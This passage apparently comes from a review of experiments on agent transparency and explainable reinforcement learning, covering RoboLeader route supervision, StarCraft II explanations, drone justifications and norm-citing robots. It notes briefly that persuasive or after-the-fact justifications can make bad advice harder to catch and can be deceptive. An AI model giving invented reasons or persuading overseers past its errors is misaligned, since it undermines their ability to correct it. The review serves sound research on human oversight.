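Decision times are also inconclusive. The researchers expected complacent people to decide quickly. Wrong acceptances averaged 6.1 seconds when supervisors saw only the reason and 7.9 seconds when they also saw the time. By that standard, the reason-only group, which made the best decisions, was more complacent when it made this mistake, but the difference was not significant.

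Experiment 2 offers only weak support. Again, supervisors who saw the time rejected fewer wrong proposals than those who saw only the reason (4.5 against 5.1), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also spotted fewer threats on the cameras than the reason-only group (40 against 48, a difference of borderline significance), so the longer messages may have distracted them from the cameras.

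The claim that ambiguous additions encourage complacency therefore depends mainly on one comparison between two groups of 20. A fourth group that saw the same times with a clear rule for using them could have made the claim much more convincing. If that group had done well, ambiguity would be a more likely cause of the complacency than the amount of text.

### More on the map, more rejections

Supervisors in Experiment 2 who saw no reasons for the agent's proposals rejected 83% of the wrong ones, slightly more than the best group in Experiment 1. Wright and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that knowing the surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent doesn't explain its proposals.

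But the same supervisors also rejected 31% of the right proposals, up from 7% in Experiment 1. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates the ability to tell right from wrong proposals from a general readiness to reject:

d′ = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of right proposals rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a person who guesses scores 0. The scores calculated from the group averages are roughly 1.4, 2.2 and 1.7 for the three conditions of Experiment 1, in the order of the table, and 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3 for Experiment 2.

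On this measure, the fuller map barely improved the judgement of supervisors who saw no reasons (from 1.4 to 1.5). It mostly made them more willing to reject the agent's suggestions. Wright and colleagues similarly say that hazards on both routes gave people more grounds for rejecting a detour. Total scores in Experiment 2 were between 13.2 and 13.4 out of 18, not much better than the 12 someone would get by accepting every suggestion.

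RoboLeader's reasons also made no significant difference to either kind of error in Experiment 2, though they may have helped some supervisors. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested little tendency towards complacency rejected more wrong proposals than the others, but only when RoboLeader gave reasons.

Comparisons between the two experiments need some caution because they involved different people, and RoboLeader's reasons changed along with the map. The notification-only groups are the cleanest comparison because only the map differed for them.

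### "Why are you on your current route?"

The RoboLeader experiments, unlike the swarm study, asked supervisors for a reason. Shortly after each decision, command messaged them to ask, "Why are you on your current route?" They could tick one or more answers, such as avoiding a bomb, avoiding fog or "Route Clear".

In Experiment 1, the average scores were 11.4 with notification only, 13.2 with a reason and 11.2 with a reason and time. In Experiment 2, they were 14.8, 13.2 and 15.2. No difference within either experiment was significant. So in Experiment 1, RoboLeader's reasons greatly improved supervisors' decisions without clearly improving the reasons they gave. With only 20 people in each group, though, the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

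The question is also an odd test of whether people understood RoboLeader, because it is about the supervisor's route. Suppose RoboLeader proposes a detour around a bomb, but command has reported that the bomb is gone. A supervisor who stays on the road can correctly tick "Route Clear". That is a good reason to overrule RoboLeader, but it isn't RoboLeader's reason for proposing the detour.

Another supervisor might accept the detour and tick "Avoid Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device). That answer correctly explains why the agent proposed the detour but doesn't justify accepting it, since there is no longer a bomb to avoid. A single score for "why" therefore can't assess both supervisors fairly.

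The list of answers also made the task easier, because the hazard on the map was always one of the options. Supervisors could recognise a reason they might not have produced unprompted, and even those who never saw RoboLeader's reasons could work out the answer from the map.

### Good decisions without the agent's reasons

A supervisor could judge RoboLeader's proposals well without knowing the reasons for them. Wright and colleagues note that supervisors in every condition had all the information they needed to choose the route without the agent's suggestion. A supervisor who ignored RoboLeader's messages and compared the map with command's reports could have scored 18 out of 18.

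Poor decisions don't show ignorance of the agent's reasons either. In Experiment 1, two groups of supervisors read which hazard had prompted the detour, and one of them also saw a time. One group rejected 81% of the wrong proposals and the other 56%. A supervisor can know that RoboLeader is avoiding a bomb but miss the message that the bomb is gone.

Some supervisors probably rejected a detour because they saw that RoboLeader had based it on a hazard that had since cleared. For them, the agent's reason was part of their own reason for rejecting the plan. But their decisions alone don't distinguish them from supervisors who rejected the detour after only reading the map.

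The experimenters could have told them apart in Experiment 2. Suppose RoboLeader recommends a detour and gives a bomb high weight, a sniper medium weight and fog low weight. The experimenters could have asked supervisors whether it would still recommend the detour if only the fog remained, then removed the bomb and sniper and rerun the planner to check their answers. Supervisors could not have worked out the answer from the map alone, because it doesn't show how RoboLeader weighs each hazard.

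### Choosing between two mission plans

Adding information was more clearly helpful in another Army-sponsored experiment (Mercado and colleagues, 2016, summarised in Barnes, Chen and Hill, *Humans and Autonomy*, 2017). Participants defended a coastal military base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. In each of 24 scenarios, an agent presented two plans and preferred plan A. Alerts during the scenario supported plan A 63% of the time and plan B 37%, so participants had to decide when to overrule the agent.

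Each participant worked through eight scenarios at each of three levels of the SAT model: the plan alone, the plan with reasoning, and the plan with reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty. Performance improved as the level rose. At the two higher levels, participants were less likely to accept the agent's choice when it was wrong and less likely to reject it when it was right. Neither workload nor response times increased. Barnes and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not accuracy at each level, so the size of the effects can't be compared with the RoboLeader results.

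A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, also from 2016, separated uncertainty from the other projections. Showing uncertainty improved performance further, most clearly when plan A was wrong. In the first experiment, people had also trusted the agent more at the highest level, but showing uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in the follow-up.

Information about uncertainty helped here, while information about a report's age hurt RoboLeader's supervisors, perhaps because uncertainty about a plan's outcome bears directly on which plan to choose, whereas RoboLeader's supervisors had to work out for themselves what an old report implied. This is a guess, because the two tasks differed in many other ways. For example, participants in the base-defence experiments could compare two plans side by side.

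That comparison also lets operators choose well without understanding the planner. Barnes and colleagues say that in the full system on which the simulation was based, the agent's processing is opaque to the operator, who compares the plans by measures such as fuel use and time to reach the target.

### Asking observers about a robot

In the Autonomous Squad Member project, researchers asked "why" questions of people who only watched a robotic mule. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested an early version of the mule's display with 45 college students. The students watched an icon of the robot move along a predefined path and answered questions about it, but they had no plans to accept or reject.

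One group of 15 saw only the current state of the robot's battery, communications, sensors and mechanical parts. A second group also saw zones that helped or endangered the robot, such as smooth ground or an area where enemies might be jamming its signals. A third group saw these zones with uncertainty marked, along with the resources the robot was expected to have at the end.

Asked "Why were the resources reduced?", the first group answered correctly 31% of the time, the second 86% and the third 79%. These differences are weaker evidence that a display can help people explain an agent than they appear, because the first group's display did not show the hazard zones. Its members could not see the cause, so the correct answer for them was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues judged this unfair and left the question out of their comparison of all three groups.

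They also left the "why" question out of a second comparison, between the two groups that could see the zones, because answers to it correlated too strongly with answers to a question about which hazard the robot had last passed through (r = 0.82). Neither of their main significance tests therefore covers the "why" question. The correlation also suggests that observers may have explained the loss of resources simply by remembering the last red zone.

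More importantly, the question was about what had happened to the robot, not what it had decided. An observer could know that rough ground had worn down the robot's mechanical parts without knowing why it had crossed that ground. In the simulation, the robot followed a predefined path, so it made no decision for an observer to explain.

The first comparison used four questions that every group could answer, such as which resources were currently in good condition. The groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. Their overall patterns of answers differed significantly, but follow-up tests found no significant difference on any single question. The richer displays gave observers facts to cite as causes, but there was little sign that they improved observers' general understanding of the robot's state.

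A later experiment with the robot, also summarised by Barnes and colleagues, found that predictions improved situation awareness and trust. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, whereas it had improved decisions in the base-defence follow-up. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out in which settings and formats showing uncertainty is useful.

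## Explaining and predicting agents that play strategy games

RoboLeader's supervisors could often work out the right route from the map without knowing how the software weighed each hazard. People have less information when an agent has learned its behaviour, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Researchers have studied this problem by having people watch an agent play a game, then predict what it will do next or explain why it acts as it does.

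Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring a high total reward.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers built a simple game so that everyone would see the same decisions. On each turn, an agent attacked one of four quadrants of a map, which held objects such as enemy forts, enemy tanks and friendly cities. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies, and lost points when it or its friends were damaged.

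For each possible attack, the agent predicts the total reward it will eventually receive, and it chooses the attack with the highest prediction. Normally this prediction is a single number. The researchers split it into six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and the sum runs over the types of reward, c. Reward bars display the separate parts for each possible attack. Suppose the agent predicts +90 for destroying an enemy fort and −30 for damage to friendly forts if it attacks quadrant 1, and +50 and −10 if it attacks quadrant 2. It attacks quadrant 1 because the total is higher (60 versus 40), and the bars show that it does so despite predicting more damage to friendly forts.

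The agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so someone who reads the bars correctly knows which expected gains and losses determined its choice to attack. But the bars don't show which features of the map produced those estimates.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. To produce them, Anderson and colleagues changed one feature of the game map at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, removing a tank or altering an object's health by 30%. The more a change affected the agent's prediction, the brighter the colour on the saliency map.

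This is similar to the test of deleting a traffic jam and running the route planner again. However, the saliency map measures how much the predicted reward changes, so an object can be bright even if the agent would have chosen the same attack without it.

### Better descriptions, uneven predictions

The 124 participants had no training in AI, but most had played strategy games. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so each prediction tested what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

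The researchers scored these descriptions by looking for 18 ideas. Four basic ones, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25% each. Participants earned small bonuses for finer points, such as saying that the agent cared about its *future* score. They lost a little for errors, such as saying that it tried to preserve its own health.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

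Some of this advantage may come from participants repeating the tutorial, which explained that the bars showed the agent's forecast of its future score. Participants who wrote that the agent maximised its future score therefore earned credit for something the experimenters had almost told them. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars.

Eight participants found a flaw in the agent, which is a stronger sign of understanding. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, although it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the flaw to the agent's training, during which it made some random moves and a few of them hit friends. Its predictions still included the penalties for such accidents after the random moves had stopped.

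All eight had seen reward bars. Their explanation matched the agent's calculations, and nobody could have got it from the tutorial. But it would not justify an attack, because the danger the agent was allowing for no longer existed.

Better descriptions did not reliably come with better predictions. Prediction accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. On three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both displays predicted worst and the group that saw neither predicted best.

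For one of these decisions, a participant who had been given no explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another participant, who had seen both displays, chose the wrong target after trying to consider the agent's own health, which objects were friends and the agent's supposed preference for healthier enemies.

The simple rule worked there, but it was not how the agent made decisions. At two other decisions, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Explanations seemed to help some people at a third difficult decision, where the agent attacked a fort instead of a tank that threatened a friend. About three-quarters of participants got this wrong, and most of those who got it right had seen reward bars.

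Anderson and colleagues think the two displays together overwhelmed people. Seeing both added more time than the sum of what each display added alone, and participants who saw both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Another, simpler reason is probably that a description can earn full marks for naming the factors the agent considers, while a prediction also depends on how much weight the agent gives each one. Someone may know that the agent weighs damage to enemies against damage to friends and still be unable to tell which of four attacks has the highest total.

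### A causal graph for "why" questions

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), participants could ask directly about an agent's actions. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which each side gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army to destroy the other. The agent could choose among four actions, and the researchers described the state of the game with nine variables.

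The researchers drew a graph of how the actions affect these variables. For example, building supply depots gives the agent more depots, which lead to more soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. They chose the direction of each link by hand, and their software learned its strength from recorded play.

When someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the software follows the links from that action to the rewards at the end of the graph. It reports the immediate result (more depots) and the goal (destroying enemy units and buildings). In longer chains, it leaves out the steps in between to keep the answer short.

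To explain why the agent did not build barracks instead, the software compares two chains. In the researchers' example, the agent has one depot, and the graph estimates that it would need three before barracks became the better choice. The software's answer is that a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer omits the numbers one and three, which the person could have used to predict when the agent would build barracks.

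The experiment had 120 participants, with 30 in each of four conditions. After watching five clips and reading any explanations they were given, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average prediction score (of 16) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| A variable that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
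| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Simpler causal graph | 10.90 |

The simpler graph led to significantly better predictions than either the single variable or no explanation. The detailed graph did not differ significantly from any other condition. Giving no credit for "I don't know" answers barely changes the averages, so people who saw the simpler graph got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people who saw no explanation.

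Trust did not differ significantly between conditions on any of the four measures: confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. People who saw the simpler graph made better predictions, but they also did not rate their explanations as significantly more helpful for understanding.

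A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges a deeper limitation. The graph models how the game works, not how the agent chooses. Its answers therefore give reasons why an action would be a good idea, which are closer to justifications than to explanations.

Such answers can still improve predictions if the agent plays well, because a good player usually does what there is good reason to do. But if the agent built depots out of a bad habit, the graph could provide a good reason for building them anyway. Reward bars would be more likely to reveal the habit, just as they revealed the exaggerated penalties in Anderson's game.

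### What people wrote in their own words

In the follow-up, people also had to explain an agent themselves. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and received causal explanations, simpler explanations or none. In each of eight rounds, they predicted the agent's next action and then wrote an explanation of its behaviour, which produced 240 explanations.

The researchers grouped participants' written answers by theme. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks, followed by future actions. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack. Participants described causes even when they had seen no explanations.

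This shows what people include in their explanations, but not whether the explanations were right. The researchers do not report checking them against the agent's policy, though some would have been easy to check. For example, one participant wrote that the best number of supply depots was two and that the agent should build them before barracks. The researchers could have started the agent with one, two or three depots and recorded what it built next.

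Participants in the 2020 StarCraft II study also explained their predictions in writing, but the researchers used those answers just to exclude people who wrote gibberish or only a word or two.

To bring its explanations closer to the agent's own choices, the follow-up trained a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests, to copy the agent's policy. It also added a likely future action to each explanation. The tree matched 97% of the StarCraft II agent's actions, so its tests predicted those actions well, although the agent did not use the tests to choose them.

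Ninety people then tried out the new explanations in three tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | No explanation | Causal graph | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an agent fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Predict an agent rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Choose one's own next action in a joint building task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations did significantly better than the causal graph only in the building task, where participants had to say what they themselves would do next to help the agent. The clearest gain was therefore in working with the agent, which people can do without accurately explaining why it acts.

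### How commentators and viewers gather evidence

People have to notice what an agent did before they can explain it, and in a fast game that is difficult even for professionals. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 commentators in ten StarCraft II tournament games. The players were human, but the commentators, like an agent's supervisor, had to make sense of someone else's decisions by watching.

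They almost always kept open a panel showing what each player was producing. When a fight was about to start, they often opened a list of each side's units, and sometimes checked the losses afterwards. They also switched to one player's limited view of the map 36 times, usually to judge what that player's scouts had found.

Of the commentators' 1,024 explanations, 595 described what was happening and 376 described what could happen next. Only 27 explained why a player had done something, and 6 explained why a player had not. An explanation could belong to several categories. Dodge and colleagues suggest that reasons take too long to work out during live play, because the commentator has to connect an earlier event with a later action. The audience may also know the game well enough to need few reasons.

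Commentators often explained a player's actions with general rules of good play. One said that a player facing several enemy units needed more fighters and would therefore have fewer workers. This justifies the player's choice, but the player may have had another reason for it. The researchers classified each explanation by the questions it answered and did not test whether it was accurate.

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) showed ten pairs of experienced players a recording of a 16-minute game and told them that one side was an AI, though both sides were human professionals. The pairs could pause, rewind and move around the map as they tried to understand the supposed AI's decisions.

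The ten pairs of participants asked each other 202 questions, of which 148 were about what was happening and only 21 were about why a player had or had not done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202, so the proportions may not be typical. People asked about half of the "why" questions when something unexpected happened or something expected did not.

The pairs also missed events that they considered important. Most of them listed building new bases among the key decisions, but seven of the ten pairs noted only some of the eight new bases. Usually a fight, or the prospect of one, had distracted them. They also stopped noting scouting decisions once the fighting began, although the scouting continued. An explanation that leaves out what the scouts found could easily miss the reason for a later attack.

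One participant inferred that the supposed AI "must have been programmed to spam", meaning to repeat an action rapidly. His explanation matched what he saw on screen, but there was no program. Watching behaviour can suggest a mechanism without providing any evidence that it exists.

### Newer tests of goals and failures

By 2025, researchers were testing more than whether people could predict an agent's next action. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) proposed asking people what an agent is trying to achieve, since an agent may take thousands of actions to reach one goal.

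In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

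| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and graph of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The video probably worked best because it let people watch the agent pursue its goal. The graph of expected rewards was mainly useful for one agent, the one trained to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. People could recognize it by the minus sign because it was the only agent with negative rewards.

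Saliency maps performed worst, and the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues think people assumed that the parts of the screen important to them would also be important to the network. The maps in the 2019 experiment helped more because each one named its feature, such as health or size.

People also could not tell how well they understood the agents. They gave the video and the description of the next action almost the same rating for understanding (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), although they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. When they saw the description and felt very confident, they were right only 21% of the time. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, which may have lowered the scores. Even so, a supervisor's feeling of understanding seems to be a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct.

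The results were much better when people had to find the cause of a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw generated images of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to take the right action.

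With these images, people identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% without them and about 6% by guessing. People who saw the images also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took no longer to answer.

This is good evidence that an explanation can help people name a true cause, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. But they had deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never varied, so the generated images would tend to show the original kitchen, and participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. Finding the cause would be harder with an agent trained in many kitchens. Participants also wrote down their reasoning, but the researchers did not analyse it.

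Accurate explanations can also be of little use. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people cooked with an agent in the video game Overcooked. The agent selects a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then carries it out. Some participants read or heard the agent's current subtask as they played, but this did not significantly improve the team's performance. Those who heard it also felt less of a bond with the agent.

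The messages were true, since the subtask directed the agent's movements. However, they did not include the agent's reason for choosing the onion over a dish, and the agent keeps no record of the alternatives it considered. Someone who repeated the message could explain why the agent stepped towards the onions but not why it decided to fetch one.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that Madumal's approach needs experts to draw the causal graph, and that in games with many units its links can be too obvious to help. For example, viewers can already see that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. The researchers' software learns the links from recorded games, using variables that experts choose, such as the number of workers. In a small study, experts found the software useful for inspecting strategies, but their opinions do not show whether the experts could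 explain a particular decision correctly.

Prediction also remains a common test. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more prediction questions correctly when given explanations of how several agents depend on one another than when given explanations of each agent alone. *ReShap* (2026) describes a test in which people receive a readable version of an agent's policy and work out which action it would take. They can pass by following the policy's rules without knowing why the agent learned them.

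## Which justifications help a supervisor

Researchers designed most of the explanations in the game experiments to help people understand an agent. Some agents also give reasons to persuade people, for example when they recommend something surprising. Such justifications may help people accept more of the agent's advice, predict its actions, catch its errors, or say who should answer for the result. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because a reason that persuades people to follow advice can also make bad advice harder to notice.

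### Deciding when to justify advice

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues designed a system in which drones advise a person searching for hidden objects. They define a justification as an explanation that a robot gives to convince or influence a person who expects something different.

They tested the system in a two-dimensional online game. They also described a concept for an augmented reality version, which would draw arrows and maps over the person's real surroundings.

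In the game, the player looks for buried treasure in a maze of 18 by 27 squares while the drones fly over it and take unreliable readings. The software keeps a map of the probability that each square holds treasure, updates it after every reading, and uses it to recommend the player's best path.

The recommended path can change suddenly because of a reading the player doesn't know about. To decide whether to justify the change, the software first estimates what the player expects. It assumes that the player still believes the last guidance they received, and compares that path with the new one in two ways.

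The first comparison, D, is the difference between the reward the software now expects from the new path and the reward the player presumably expects from the old one. The second, T, measures how far the paths diverge:

T = Σ δ^d

The sum runs over the squares that lie on one path but not the other, d is each square's distance from the player, and δ is a number below 1. Closer squares count more because people care more about changes close to them. If δ is 0.9, a square next to the player adds 0.9 and a square ten away adds 0.35.

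The value of a justification is then

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

where the designers choose the four weights. They also set a cost, C, for interrupting the player with something to read. The software gives a justification only when V is greater than C.

Suppose the player is walking towards a square with a 60% chance of treasure. New readings cut that chance to 20% and raise the chance for a square behind the player to 60%. D is close to zero because the expected reward has hardly changed. But the player now has to turn around, so T is large and the software will probably justify its advice.

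The weak point is that the software guesses what the player expects. A player who had already decided to ignore the old path would not be surprised in the way the software assumes.

To test the timing rule, Luebbers and colleagues showed recordings of three games to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The recordings paused whenever a justification could appear, and the students rated how useful it would be on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.3 when justifications came every turn, 2.7 when they came every fourth turn, and 4.2 when the software chose the moment. The last two schedules both had five justifications per game, so fewer interruptions alone can't explain the students' preference. It is still unclear whether better timing improves decisions, because the students only watched the games, and the main experiment used the timing rule for everyone who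 received justifications.

### More compliance without more trust

The software could justify a new path with either payoffs or evidence. A payoff justification was a sentence comparing the two paths by the total number of treasures the player could expect or by the number of moves to the next treasure. An evidence justification showed the old and new probabilities of finding treasure, either across the whole maze or only at the two destinations. Luebbers and colleagues call these "policy-centric" and "environment-centric" justifications.

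The evidence is closer to an explanation, because the software uses those probabilities to choose the path. The payoffs show that the new path is better, but not why.

The experiment compared the four versions with a fifth group that received no justification. Luebbers and colleagues analysed the games of 91 people, with 17 to 19 in each group. Each person played two rounds of 60 turns and earned five cents per treasure. The trust ratings come from the 80 people whose survey answers were usable. The table combines the two payoff groups into one and the two evidence groups into another.

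| Measure | Payoffs | Evidence | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns with a justification | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move, on turns with a justification | 1.7 s | 2.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For the group without justifications, the second and fourth rows cover the turns on which the software would have given one.

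Players who saw payoffs followed significantly more advice and found significantly more treasure than players who saw evidence or no justification. But they trusted the system significantly less than players who saw evidence, and rated it as less intelligent. Neither kind of justification changed trust significantly compared with giving none. A designer who measured only trust would have chosen to show evidence, even though showing payoffs helped players more.

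In the second row, which covers the turns when a justification appeared, players who saw payoffs did not follow significantly more advice than players who saw nothing. The overall gain may come from a lasting effect on how people treated the advice, but it isn't clear that the payoffs persuaded them at the moments the timing rule was designed for.

Players who saw evidence took longer to move, which Luebbers and colleagues take as one sign that the evidence made them reason more actively. But the extra time may have come from the evidence display, which switched between old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds, so players had to wait to see both.

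Players found more treasure mainly because the drones gave good advice. The more of it players followed, the more treasure they found (r = 0.77). Unlike the RoboLeader experiments, the study had no condition with bad advice. The results therefore show greater acceptance of advice, which happened to help players, but do not measure whether players could detect errors.

Luebbers and colleagues recognise this danger. They expect players would have done much worse if the drones had been incompetent, and they recommend justifications based on payoffs when the robot is the better judge and on evidence when the person is. This is sensible, but they did not vary how competent the robots or the people were.

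Their augmented reality concept also bases the choice on the drone's confidence, showing payoffs for confident advice and evidence for less confident advice. If the drone was confident but wrong, the supervisor would not see the evidence when they most needed it.

### Naming the rule behind a decision

Some justifications cite a rule that the alternative would have broken. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes software that does this for a simulated shopping robot. The robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. Its first rule is never to leave the shop with anything it hasn't bought, and its second is to leave with as many items as possible. The first rule always outranks the second, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

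Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't bring everything. The software constructs an alternative in which the robot brings everything by buying the watch and stealing the glasses, then checks which rules that would break. The robot answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This answer uses the same rules and priorities that produced the decision, so it explains the decision and, for anyone who accepts the rules, justifies it.

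The software doesn't invent a reason when there is none. If the owner asks why the robot bought the glasses, the software replies that the robot could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. The robot could just as well have bought the watch.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people written dialogues with the robot. One group read the full answers. Another read vague answers, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules. A third read the same content as the first, but in clumsy wording close to the software's logical formulas.

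People who read the full answers rated their understanding of what the robot meant and how it made decisions higher than both other groups did. They also trusted it to obey norms more than the group with clumsy wording did, but not significantly more than the group with vague answers (p = 0.06). The full and clumsy answers gave the same reasons, so wording alone can change trust.

Participants didn't have to predict anything, although it would have been easy to ask them what the robot would buy if it could afford both items. The dialogues also contained no mistakes for them to catch.

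In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) insist that a robot's reasons must come from its actual reasoning. They say a system that cannot inspect its own workings could be "deceptive" if it makes up a reason afterwards. Their robot checks four things before it obeys a command: whether the speaker has authority, whether the robot is able to do the task, whether it is obliged or permitted to do it, and whether the task conforms to its norms. If a check fails, the robot refuses and cites the facts that led to the refusal.

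In one demonstration, a person asks a robot for a mug. According to the robot's database, the mug belongs to Ravenna and using someone's property requires permission, so the robot refuses and gives both facts as its reasons. In another, the robot won't walk backwards because it has no rear sensors. When the person says the area is clear, the robot answers that it doesn't trust them enough to accept this.

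Reasons like these are useful for correcting a robot because they show what would have to change. Someone could ask Ravenna, or find a person the robot trusts. But the accuracy of these reasons depends on the robot's knowledge of itself. A wheeled robot refuses to squat because it doesn't know how. After a person teaches it the steps, it refuses again because it doesn't know how to crouch. The real obstacle is that it has no legs, but nobody had entered that in its database. A supervisor who believed the robot might then waste time teaching it to crouch.

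Scheutz and colleagues describe demonstrations and do not measure whether such answers help people supervise the robot.

### Why this and not that

The shopping robot's best answers compare what it did with something it could have done. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies this kind of answer in agents whose programs represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Each agent has a tree of goals and possible plans, and the software finds the reasons for an action by tracing the action's place in the tree.

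In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why?" contains six reasons, including that Ann, who has better coffee, isn't in her office, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to paying at a shop. If someone asks why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the software drops every reason that applies equally to both cards. The two that remain are that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

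In 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers stayed about the same length even when full answers grew beyond ten reasons. Winikoff then asked people to judge the decisions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Of the 104 people in the analysis, some read full explanations, some read contrastive ones and some read none.

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones. For the pancake robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People who read no explanation were in between, at 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ significantly from either group. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

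Preferences were also mixed, with people favoring the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two, and neither clearly in the other two. Winikoff suspects that a contrastive answer fails when it rules out an alternative the person never had in mind. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone wondering "why now?" would want to know. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

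This problem could also affect the treasure game, since its software always contrasts the new path with the old one, even if the player is wondering about a third path.

Winikoff measured trust, preference, confidence and people's own sense of understanding. The agents were trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study can't show whether contrastive answers would help anyone notice a bad decision.

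### Plausible reasons for a frog's moves

The robots in the last three studies draw their reasons from the rules, facts or plans behind their decisions. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, deliberately gave up that connection in favor of reasons that sound like what a person would say in the same situation, because these are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow. They say that such "rationales" need not reveal how the agent decided.

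Sixty people played the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and said aloud why they made each move. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these moves and comments to train a neural network to produce a reason for a move in a given game position. A "focused" version received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog. A "complete" version received the whole board and tended to produce longer reasons with more planning. For the same move to the right, the focused version's reason was to avoid nearby cars, while the complete version's was to get to the centre and have more time to react.

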